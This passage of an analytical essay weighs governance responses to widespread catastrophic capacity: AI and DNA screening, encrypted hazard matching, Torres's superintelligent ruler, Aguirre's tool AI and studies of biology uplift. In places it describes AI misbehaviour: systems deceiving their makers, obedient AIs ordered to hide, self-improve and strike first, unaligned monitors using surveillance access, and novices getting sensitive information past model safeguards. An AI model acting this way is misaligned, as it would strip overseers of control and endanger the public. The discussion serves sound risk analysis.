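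Current law falls far short of these proposals. No treaty gives inspectors the right to verify a halt. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. American export controls restrict where companies may sell advanced chips, but this doesn't reveal what happens to the chips afterwards. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when they train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The rule relies on self-reporting, so it would do little against a developer who wanted to hide.

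### Checking who uses an AI service

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can also check its customers. It may ask for a phone number and payment details, and for an identity document before it allows access to sensitive capabilities. Software checks each request and answer, and blocks those that seem to help with a weapon. Because a dangerous project can consist of many harmless-looking questions, other software may look for patterns across a customer's conversations. Staff can review what it finds, close the account and, in a serious case, tell the police.

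Identity checks can also make a service less restrictive. Without them, a company has to give a vaccine researcher and an anonymous stranger the same answer, and if it worries about the stranger it will refuse both. If it knows that the researcher works at a reputable laboratory, it can help the researcher and still refuse the stranger. The drawback is that researchers without a well-known employer may have to prove that they are harmless.

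In the United States, these checks are largely up to the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires companies to establish who each user is.

Misuse screening can also grow from a targeted measure into something close to general surveillance. A DNA company learns which sequences its customers buy, but an AI company may see what hundreds of millions of people ask about their health, marriages, work and politics. It has to read all of it to find the few requests that suggest misuse, so monitoring this one service covers a good deal of private life. Companies can reduce the harm by having software do the reading and quickly deleting whatever it does not flag. But the turnkey problem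 remains, since a government could change the retention rule.

### Restricting dangerous knowledge

Knowledge can also be a checkpoint, as long as few people have it. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages, bank transfers and software updates. The agency wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found with AI.

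The companies did not announce a pause, but they wrote in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

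Secrecy is more likely to help with a weak cipher than in Bostrom's story about Szilard, because software makers can replace the cipher, whereas nobody could have made glass and batteries safe. Keeping the weakness secret for a few months may therefore help a lot. But software makers can only fix it if somebody tells them, and each person who knows makes a leak more likely. Replacing the cipher also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later.

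If Goldwasser is right that others will make the same discoveries, pausing the research, rather than just keeping its results quiet, would leave defenders knowing less than their attackers. It would also matter who was in charge, because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and so has a use for weaknesses that nobody else knows about. A small team under its guidance would keep dangerous knowledge away from lone attackers, but would concentrate it in an agency that already has enormous surveillance powers.

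### Matching data without revealing it

Screening involves sensitive information, since a company's DNA orders can reveal what it is working on and a detailed list of hazards could help an attacker. Structured transparency is the idea that each party should learn only what it needs. It could allow orders to be compared with the list while keeping both private. The following design does this with encryption, whereas Bostrom's version of structured transparency used a hundred randomly chosen citizens.

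Suppose a public formula turns each stretch of DNA into a number, h. The supplier wants to know whether h is on the hazard list. Two independent organisations, perhaps a regulator and a scientific academy, hold secret numbers a and b.

1. The supplier picks a random number r and calculates hʳ, which disguises the order.
2. The first key-holder raises the result to the power a, and the second raises it to the power b. Neither can tell what the customer ordered.
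3. The supplier reverses its own disguise and is left with h to the power a × b, a code that it could not have calculated alone.
4. The key-holders have already turned every hazard into a code in the same way. The supplier looks for its code among theirs.

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, but a small prime such as 23 makes it easy to follow by hand. Let h be 4, r be 2, a be 3 and b be 5. The supplier sends 4², or 16. The first key-holder calculates 16³, which leaves a remainder of 2, and the second calculates 2⁵, which leaves 9. To reverse the disguise, the supplier raises 9 to the sixth power, which leaves 3. (Six works because powers of 4 repeat every eleven steps here, and 2 × 6 is one more than eleven.) Calculating 4¹⁵ directly also leaves 3. If 3 is among the hazard codes, the order matches. The key-holders see only 16 and 2, and would see different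 numbers if somebody placed the same order again with a new r. A real system would use primes hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent method, so that nobody could work backwards by trial and error.

The supplier still has to know where to send the parcel, but the authorities do not need the name of every customer whose order matches. The supplier can encrypt the name and divide the key among five organisations so that any three can decrypt the name together. One way to do this is to make the key the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and give each organisation a different point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, so any three organisations can calculate the key, but two learn nothing about it because infinitely many parabolas pass through their points. The five organisations might be a court, a biosafety regulator, a privacy commissioner, a scientific academy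 and an industry body. They would look at the matching sequence and the customer's stated purpose, and identify the customer only if three of them agreed that the order needed investigating.

A similar method could help with Esvelt's problem of split orders. The key-holders could give each customer the same code name with every supplier. A shared computer could then detect when one code name had bought several pieces of the same hazard, without revealing the customer's identity. But harmless orders would often match short pieces by chance and cause false alarms, because there are only about a billion possible sequences of 15 letters, compared with about 10³⁰ of 50. Somebody who bought under several identities would also have several code names, so the computer might not link their orders.

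Encryption does not ensure that the list is a good one. The system would miss a hazard that nobody had listed, and it would work just as well if an official secretly added something that was not a hazard. That would do limited damage on a list of DNA sequences, but a government could use the same method to search private messages for banned political texts. The key-holders would therefore have to approve each addition, and inspectors would need to examine it. The design also depends on no government being able to replace three of the five key-holders, and on sound cryptography. If somebody found a fast way to work backwards from the disguised numbers, past orders and names might become readable, which is another reason for defenders to learn about such weaknesses early.

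### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen has proposed a more ambitious goal, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He asks whether anyone could design a surveillance system that increases liberty. Such a system would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the ability to develop most science and technology.

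Nielsen offers this idea as a counterpart to proposals for provably safe AI. Proving that one AI system is safe doesn't protect against somebody who builds a dangerous one. Surveillance could catch that person, and Nielsen thinks it is more naturally suited to prevention, and to a monopoly, than computing is. He suggests that safe AI might follow from good surveillance. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

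Nielsen is optimistic because surveillance agencies have tried so few ways to prevent abuse. Most have hardly any outside oversight, rarely share the work among organisations with different motives, and often face no real competition. He thinks simple changes might prevent many of the worst abuses. He thinks the messaging app Signal shows what can happen when the people running a system try to put its users first.

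He says that developing the idea would take much more work, and some of the missing parts are fundamental. He does not say what the system would watch, so it could cover a few laboratories or every home. He gives examples of what "beneficial" would include but no way to settle conflicts between them, such as when a line of research is both valuable and dangerous. He does not say who would check the guarantees, or what would happen if the people running the system stopped honouring them. A mathematical proof could show that a computer releases a name only when three key-holders approve, but it could not show that they would refuse a request from a frightened president.

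Two of his points are also in tension, because surveillance will be hard to keep competitive if it is naturally a monopoly. One answer might be a single system in which rival organisations check one another, as the five key-holders do, though this would allow only limited competition. Provably beneficial surveillance is still a research goal, so it is not evidence that comprehensive surveillance could be made safe.

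### Conditions under which targeted monitoring fails

Imperfect checks can still stop most attackers if each attacker has to pass several. Suppose an attacker needs advice from an AI service, a DNA order and a piece of special equipment, and each provider stops 70 per cent of attackers. If the three checks are independent, only 2.7 per cent of attackers pass them all. In the first section's table, that would be enough for a median survival time of 1,000 years with 100,000 capable people, but not with a million. However, the checks may not be independent, because the patience and respectable job that help an attacker pass one check might also help them pass the others.

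Monitoring materials does little to prevent attacks when those materials are widely available. Plutonium is rare and there are fairly few DNA suppliers, but a cyberattack needs only a computer and an internet connection. To stop cyberattacks by controlling equipment, a government would have to watch everyone who owns a computer, so the only practical things to monitor are the AI services that help with the attack.

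Those checkpoints also disappear if people can copy the service and run it privately. An AI company's filters have no effect on a downloaded open-weight model or a stolen copy of a closed one. Benchtop synthesisers pose a similar problem for DNA suppliers, which is why the new American policy puts the check inside the machine. That may work for a machine with a known manufacturer and a network connection, but it will not work for an old machine or one whose owner has learned how to remove the check. Monitoring of this kind may still lengthen what Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

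Another difficulty is that some countries may stay outside the system. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that trade could bring in many foreign suppliers without a treaty. If the United States admits only DNA from companies that screen, foreign companies that want to sell there will have a reason to screen. A supplier that sells only in its own country will have no such reason, and a pathogen made with its DNA could spread to other countries. For a halt on AI, the few companies that make advanced chips could refuse to supply a country that rejects inspections, but this would work only until that country could make its own.

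The remaining governments could put pressure on such a country, improve their own defences, or try to control what comes in from it. Border control is easier for plutonium, which is heavy and scarce, than for DNA, which fits in an envelope, or advice from an AI model, which travels over the internet. Controlling DNA and AI advice at the border would mean opening private post and reading private messages.

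## The view that aligned AI is the way out, and its critics

A government that cannot stop threats from crossing its borders may fail to protect its citizens however closely it watches them. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019), a scholar of global catastrophic risks, argues that the technologies that let small groups attack also reduce states' ability to enforce the law, so states could not save themselves through more surveillance. Torres holds that the only plausible escape would be to let a friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, run a world order.

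Torres's argument for working on alignment begins with the fear that people will turn against one another and that only a powerful AI could stop them. Many other arguments begin with the fear that a powerful AI might itself turn against people. If Torres is right, the spread of catastrophic capacity makes alignment urgent even for somebody who never had that second worry.

### Torres's argument for a superintelligent ruler

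In an essay for Nautilus, Torres discusses a man in California who tricked women and teenage girls into downloading software that recorded them, so he could blackmail them. The FBI caught him and he went to prison for six years. In *The Future of Violence*, Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum imagine somebody doing the same from Nigeria. They point out that many countries lack the will or the means to prosecute or extradite such a person.

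Torres then turns to much larger attacks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described drones an inch across, each carrying an explosive charge of a gram or two. Three people could write the software and send ten million of them into New York in three lorries. If one in ten found its target, the drones would kill a million people. The political scientist Daniel Deudney calls this kind of danger "omniviolence". Thomas Hobbes argued that people give up some freedom in return for the state's protection, and Torres doubts that the state system can survive once states can no longer provide that protection.

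The argument has five steps:

1. Technology is giving small groups the power to attack anyone, anywhere, on a large scale.
2. States will therefore lose the ability to protect people, which is what justifies their authority.
3. Surveillance cannot restore this ability, because it relies on the same weakened power to enforce the law.
4. A friendly superintelligence could keep order fairly across the whole world.
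5. Nothing else could.

Russell's example leaves out the manufacturer, who would have to make ten million armed drones and sell them to three customers. It assumes that people will be able to buy such drones as they buy guns now. Banning these sales, or requiring sellers to report large orders, might be enough to prevent the attack. A pathogen is a better example for Torres because it copies itself, so the attackers would not have to buy anything in bulk.

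The blackmail case shows that some states do not cooperate, but it does not show that states cannot protect people. Extradition treaties and better-funded police would help. States also survive a lot of crime that they fail to prevent. Hobbes's "war of all against all" begins only when people in general stop relying on the state, and Torres's essay gives no estimate of how many attacks that would take.

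The claim that surveillance cannot help is doubtful because someone able to kill many people may still be unable to resist arrest. Somebody growing a pathogen in a rented flat might kill millions by releasing it, but until then two police officers could stop them. Surveillance would fail if the plotter lived beyond the reach of any cooperative police force, or if attackers could frighten officers and judges into leaving them alone, as some drug gangs do. Small drones that hunt chosen individuals might make such intimidation much easier. Torres's premise is therefore more plausible for such weapons than for pathogens, Bostrom's most serious case.

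A superintelligent ruler would also have to know what people were doing. Torres thinks Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon may be better than one catastrophe after another, and suggests putting an algorithm in charge as a sort of "Philosopher King" so that people need not constantly worry about misuse of the data. The algorithm would replace the officials who run the surveillance, which would remain comprehensive. This answers Sanchez's worry about what later officials might do, but only if the algorithm is fair. Torres calls the proposal "fantastical" and notes that even today's uses of AI in the justice system are full of problems. Governments would also have to hand over their power, and might be unable to take it back if the system turned out to be less friendly than its makers believed.

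Torres arrives at superintelligence as the solution by ruling out the alternatives, much as Bostrom arrives at surveillance, and acknowledges that this reasoning could fail. Defensive technologies may stay ahead of offensive ones, individuals may gain less power than expected, or somebody may think of a new way to preserve the present system. The argument gives a reason to want an aligned superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to think that nothing else would work.

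### The deadline argument

A more modest argument for urgency, which doesn't require a world ruler, assumes that a few leading developers will get a dangerous AI capability first and that nearly everyone else will get it later. In the meantime, those developers have to make their systems safe enough to trust and use them to develop defences, which other people then have to install. If this takes too long, attackers will get the capability before the defences are in place.

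Let L be the time between the leaders getting the capability and everyone else getting it, and H any useful head start before the leaders get it. If making the systems trustworthy takes time A, and developing and installing defences takes time D, the defenders succeed when

A + D ≤ L + H

Suppose L is 12 months, there is no head start, A is 4 months and D is 21 months. Society then goes without protection for 13 months. At the first section's illustrative rate of attempts, and with nothing to stop them, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be about 10 per cent if a million people had the capacity to cause one, and about 66 per cent if ten million did. The risk from missing the deadline therefore depends on how many people would have the capacity and how many of them would use it.

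In this example, solving alignment instantly would shorten the gap only from 13 months to 9, because installing defences takes most of the time. Progress on control might also shorten the gap, because developers who could keep a system from doing serious harm could put it to work on vaccines or software repairs sooner, even if they were not sure it was aligned.

Defensive work has its own dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes the 2001 anthrax letters, which were sent to American media and political offices and killed five people. The FBI later said it believed the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. An AI system that designs protection against new pathogens would similarly contain information that an attacker could use, so its developers would have to guard it closely while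 rushing to put its results to use.

Governments could try to make L longer by restricting open-weight models. This might extend what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access to these models, on its own, makes the problem less visible as users move to poorly governed tools or to services in other countries. Defenders might then think they had more time than they did, because they could no longer see who had which capability.

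A head start may be more dependable. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while people and institutions keep their usual pace. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They also note that American officials held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced its trial results. Using AI to design a vaccine in an afternoon would not by itself shorten that delay.

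They conclude that people cannot leave every problem to a future aligned superintelligence. Some dangers will arrive before it does, and some remedies will no longer be available by then. For example, countries may find it easier to agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up with most of it. Governments could also remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using AI tools, and stockpile protective equipment. All of this can begin before anyone has solved alignment.

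Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about meeting the deadline under "light-touch" governance, in which companies run AI development and the government does little beyond helping them with matters such as security. Their doubts about defence are one reason. The other is that this approach would also need alignment to turn out fairly easy. They compare light-touch governance with three other scenarios and rate the risks of each:

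| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch governance | high | high | medium | medium |
| American national project | high | low | high | high |
| States threaten to sabotage one another's AI | medium | low | high | medium |
| International halt | low | low | low | medium |

The ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt, but comparing the columns is still useful. A national project could keep advanced AI away from terrorists, which is why its misuse rating is low. But it would do nothing to align the AI, and it would give one government enormous power. A policy can therefore deal with catastrophic capacity in private hands while leaving the other dangers unchanged or making them worse.

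Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, calling it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They also worry that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, which threats between states would do little to prevent.

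Their strategy therefore also includes limits on who can obtain dangerous AI. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* rejects the charge that such limits amount to a global surveillance state, because governments already enforce similar rules in many industries. This is a good answer as long as the limits apply to exports of specialised chips, but it would be a poor one if equally dangerous models ran on ordinary laptops.

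### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

Work on alignment may itself hasten the point at which many people can cause a catastrophe. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, whether or not people stay in control of it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking such a system to design a deadly virus and help release it, which a perfectly obedient system would do.

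Nielsen accepts that developers have had some success in training systems to refuse dangerous requests, but he expects other people to build systems that do not refuse. Armed forces are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds dangerous knowledge, and some open-source developers and idealists object to such limits on principle. He also cites work by Kevin Esvelt and others, who spent a few hundred dollars making an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. He thinks an unrestricted system is easier to build than an aligned one because understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, while people will go on disagreeing about which truths are too dangerous to share.

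Nielsen's main historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano began developing this technique in the mid-2010s. It made chatbots less offensive, which contributed to ChatGPT's success, and that success helped start a much more expensive race towards superintelligence. Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it anyway, to make products that customers and governments accept. Companies have much less reason to pay for safety that benefits everyone, such as preventing the spread of cheap weapons.

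He would therefore put extra effort into governance, defences outside the AI companies, or a pause. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

Nielsen thinks a safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, but that safety depends as much on the system's surroundings. He compares alignment to making safer matches, which cannot protect a city built of dry wood. He cites an estimate that Americans spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. In his view, AI companies mostly work on the system rather than its surroundings.

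The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replies that alignment *is* the goal if one superintelligence ends up in control of everything, because what happens to everyone would then depend on its aims. Torres's ruler would be such a superintelligence. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be a means to safety, and that it already attracts plenty of workers and money. He suspects alignment work has brought such a takeover closer in time while making it less likely overall.

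Nielsen's claim that the market supplies alignment is also open to challenge. Customers notice when a chatbot is rude, but they cannot tell whether a system would stay trustworthy if it became powerful enough to deceive its makers. Companies may therefore invest heavily in alignment that customers can see and too little in the kind that would prevent a takeover. If so, his objection applies much more to the first kind than to the second.

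The size of the speed-up matters too, and Nielsen gives no figure for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment research lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 20 to 10 per cent but makes superintelligence arrive two years earlier. If each lost year of preparation raises the chance of catastrophic misuse by 2 percentage points, the research removes 10 points of risk and adds 4. If each lost year adds 6 points, the research adds 12 and does more harm than good. Nielsen could therefore be right that alignment research raises the risk of misuse by speeding up AI, but wrong about what people should work on.

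A different reply is that a properly aligned system would refuse the cultist, because it would care about people in general and not just its user. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that developers will probably build obedient systems instead, since an AI that follows instructions may be easier to build than one that shares human values, and the people in charge will probably prefer one that obeys them. Obedient systems would then spread until somebody ordered theirs to hide, improve itself and strike before anybody else did. The nuclear standoff has lasted so far, but it has only nine participants, and many more people could control these systems.

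One way out the essay considers is universal surveillance by a coalition of AI systems and the people who direct them, perhaps with encryption to protect privacy. So a complete technical solution to alignment could lead back to comprehensive surveillance if attackers have the advantage and obedient systems are widely available.

A commenter pointed out that if whoever strikes first wins in this scenario, a responsible developer could use the same advantage early on to stop dangerous systems from spreading. The essay's author replied that ruthless people are more likely to act first, because decent ones hesitate to risk mass destruction. Another commenter objected to the alternative, an AI that acts on its own values. People disagree about which values are right, and they might be unable to correct a superintelligence that was mistakenly given the wrong ones and could refuse everybody. However,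 an AI that always obeys is dangerous in the hands of a bad user.

### AI as the monitor

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon relies on AI to keep its cost down. Nielsen's 2024 essay suggests another reason to use it. He imagines a nineteenth-century military leader observing the Manhattan Project. The leader could tell from the secrecy and the huge factories that something important was happening, but he wouldn't know enough physics to understand what it was. Human officers might be equally lost watching somebody follow a superintelligence's instructions. The monitor would need to understand nearly as much as the attacker's AI, so a society that relied on surveillance might have to give the job to one of its most powerful AI systems.

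An AI monitor could also protect privacy if designers wiped its memory, as Barnett and Scher suggest. The AI would watch or listen, raise an alarm if it recognised something on an agreed list of dangers, and retain nothing else. Officers could not browse through people's private lives, and blackmailers would have no archive to steal.

But wiping the memory would also remove the evidence investigators need to find out why the system had missed an attack or accused an innocent person. Some preparations look suspicious only when somebody considers several months of activity together, so the designers would have to choose between keeping records and missing some plots. Wiping the memory would not solve the turnkey problem either.

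An unaligned monitor would be dangerous because of its access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions that misalignment or a malfunction could cause people to lose control of it. A monitor with cameras in every home and authority to send armed police would be very close to this state, unlike a chatbot that can only answer questions. It would have data on which people had doubts about it, where they were and whom they had told. Its owners could reduce the danger by letting it raise alarms but not act on them, but this restriction would soon become meaningless if officials always followed its advice.

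An obedient AI monitor would be dangerous because its owner could misuse it. Monitoring 100 million people with one human officer per thousand would require 100,000 officers, any of whom might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Loyal AI would remove this check, as Amodei fears. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a regime could keep its automated staff loyal by repeatedly replacing them with fresh copies of a saved, perfectly loyal model. This would remove one of the ways Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes decay. The regime would still have to settle who inherits control of the machines.

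MacAskill and Moorhouse list surveillance and lie detection among the technologies that could help a regime entrench itself, but add that they could also expose bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup. A free society might use them mainly on the people who control its most powerful AI systems. The result depends largely on who controls the monitoring. A single leader could use it to find opponents, while joint control by a court, a legislature and a regulator would make a coup harder, as long as the three remain independent of one another.

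Designers could go further and build a monitor that refuses unlawful orders from anyone. This would replace the conscience of human officers, but it would also lock in somebody's idea of what is lawful. Later generations who tried to change a bad law might find that the system treated their attempt as a threat. But if people could easily alter the monitor, a would-be dictator could too.

### Aguirre's proposal to leave such systems unbuilt

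If both obedient and disobedient superintelligence are dangerous, people could decide not to build it, as Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human*. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. A system with only one or two of these properties can be very useful and still remain a tool, but combining all three makes people replaceable. He thinks a system that greatly exceeded human abilities in all three would be inherently uncontrollable.

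He proposes four measures:

- Developers would measure and report the computation that they use to train and run AI, with technical means of checking the figures.
- Governments would set hard caps on computation for both training and operation, enforced partly by security features in specialised chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection from this liability.
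- Regulation would get stricter with the level of risk, and the most dangerous systems would need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them.

These measures would need the same kind of inspections as verifying a halt, described in the previous section, mainly of chip makers and data centres. In place of AGI, Aguirre wants "Tool AI", which would help doctors, scientists and governments without replacing them. He does not rule out building "wise and powerful benefactors" once people know how to do so safely and humanity as a whole has chosen it. Torres's Philosopher King would still be possible, but nobody would have to depend on it in an emergency.

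Aguirre argues that many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment, including the concentration of power and the spread of the ability to make new weapons. The tool AI he proposes would deal better with concentrated power and loss of control than with weapons. A tool without autonomy cannot take over the world, but a very good tool for biology could still help a determined person make a pathogen. Tool AI would therefore also need screening and access limits, or defences strong enough to make them unnecessary.

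Aguirre's proposal has also become harder to carry out. In March 2025 he described autonomy as lagging behind AI's other abilities, but companies now sell agents that complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Governments would therefore have to reverse some of this development as well as prevent the next step. They would also have to lower the caps as training methods improved.

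### Which part of the urgency depends on widespread capacity

Even if no private person or small group ever acquired catastrophic capacity, a misaligned superintelligence in a government laboratory could disempower everyone, and a ruler with obedient automated police could do without human supporters. People would therefore have to solve alignment, and decide who controls aligned systems, before anyone built such AI. But they could take decades to do this, because the only pressure to hurry would come from competition between companies and states, which agreements could in principle slow down.

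Widespread capacity for catastrophic action adds a deadline that an agreement among the leading developers cannot remove on its own, because the danger comes from people outside the agreement. It also gives defenders a reason to use powerful AI systems before attackers get them, even though the fear of losing control of such systems is a reason to delay them until somebody understands them. A worldwide halt could address both concerns if it stopped everyone, but if only the most careful developers stopped, they would lose their lead and the time it gives them to prepare.

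If AI is what makes mass destruction easy, stopping AI development early enough stops the danger from growing. But if ordinary progress in biology makes it easy without AI, a halt leaves the danger in place and delays a technology that might have helped against it. Torres's argument is strongest in this second case, though it still requires that there be a defence for the AI to find. Nielsen, in a 2024 essay, allows for "dominant" recipes for ruin, against which no defensive technology would be of much use.

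Clean air, verified software and screened DNA orders would ease the deadline or remove it, and most of them do not require superintelligence. A society that could rely on these defences would still have to align its most powerful AI systems, but it would not have to trust one of them with a camera in every home. If nothing less than comprehensive surveillance could prevent catastrophe, the society would need a trustworthy monitor before the dangerous capability spread, and would probably have to rely on it before anyone had much experience of living under one.

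## Is the capacity for catastrophe spreading?

The faster catastrophic capacity spreads, the less time a society has to build such a monitor or make one unnecessary. Hanson doubts that this capacity is spreading at all. People who think it is spreading may mean that AI makes experts more capable, that it lets novices do what used to take an expert, or that a single act could now devastate a civilisation. The evidence is best that AI makes experts more capable. For novices, it is strong in computing and mixed in biology. Nobody has shown that a small group could now devastate a civilisation, and most of the experiments do not test this.

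### Novices in the laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This result didn't show whether a beginner using such a model could do laboratory work they couldn't do before. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other means available.

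Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest test so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that carries genes into cells in medical treatments. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher. About half could search the internet with AI tools blocked. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

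Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

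The trial is good evidence against an enormous benefit from the models of mid-2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one. Its designers had assumed that about 19 per cent of people would finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants also did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, so the trial provides little evidence about whether any of them could have carried out a whole project alone.

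Novices gained far more when the work took place entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. The researchers had expert scores for four of the tests, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

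Several smaller tests have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares most of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes another, which compared the company's new model with one already on the market.

| Test | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
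| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | laboratory work | internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | questions and programming | internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | laboratory work | control group | no evidence of uplift |
| Pilot study, 2025 | 10 people | laboratory work | control group | AI group ahead, but too few people to be sure |
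| Anthropic, 2025 | a small group | planning how to acquire a biological weapon | control group | 2.53 times as good with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| Reflection, 2026 | a small group of novices | planning how to make a dangerous virus | an older AI model, Kimi K3 | not statistically significant |

Reflection's comparison with existing models suits a company deciding whether to release its own, because a new model adds little danger if an equally helpful one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can look harmless while the help available to everyone keeps growing.

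### The tacit-knowledge objection

Many sceptics would have predicted the gap between the computer tests and the laboratory, because they argue that biology depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made this case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), using the history of state programmes whose trained scientists still struggled to reproduce one another's results. Aum Shinrikyo also failed to make its biological weapons work, despite having money and scientifically trained members.

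Hong's trial is the best experimental support for the objection. About 94 per cent of participants failed to complete the core tasks, although they had a free laboratory, two months and unlimited attempts. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows what healthy cells look like better than text does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still lists limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

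In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) answer that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and learn to follow a long procedure reliably in weeks or months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but think the simplest routes to misuse do not require it.

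The trial supports part of their reply. More than half the participants without AI managed cell culture, which was thought to depend heavily on skill passed from teacher to pupil. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA and producing the virus.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that poor manual skill was only part of the reason novices struggled with DNA assembly. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials for this task, and the original coding suggested that 56 of them had chosen correctly. But laboratory notebooks showed that many had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given bad advice about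 which materials to use, a choice that required no laboratory skill.

If all 60 had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Those who completed the task would still have had to produce the virus. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a trial with current models could well find a larger benefit.

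The advice is not yet reliable for every task. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the models AISI tested had improved on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA, from start to finish. This is compatible with the reanalysis, because participants in the trial only had to choose from a set of ready-made pieces.

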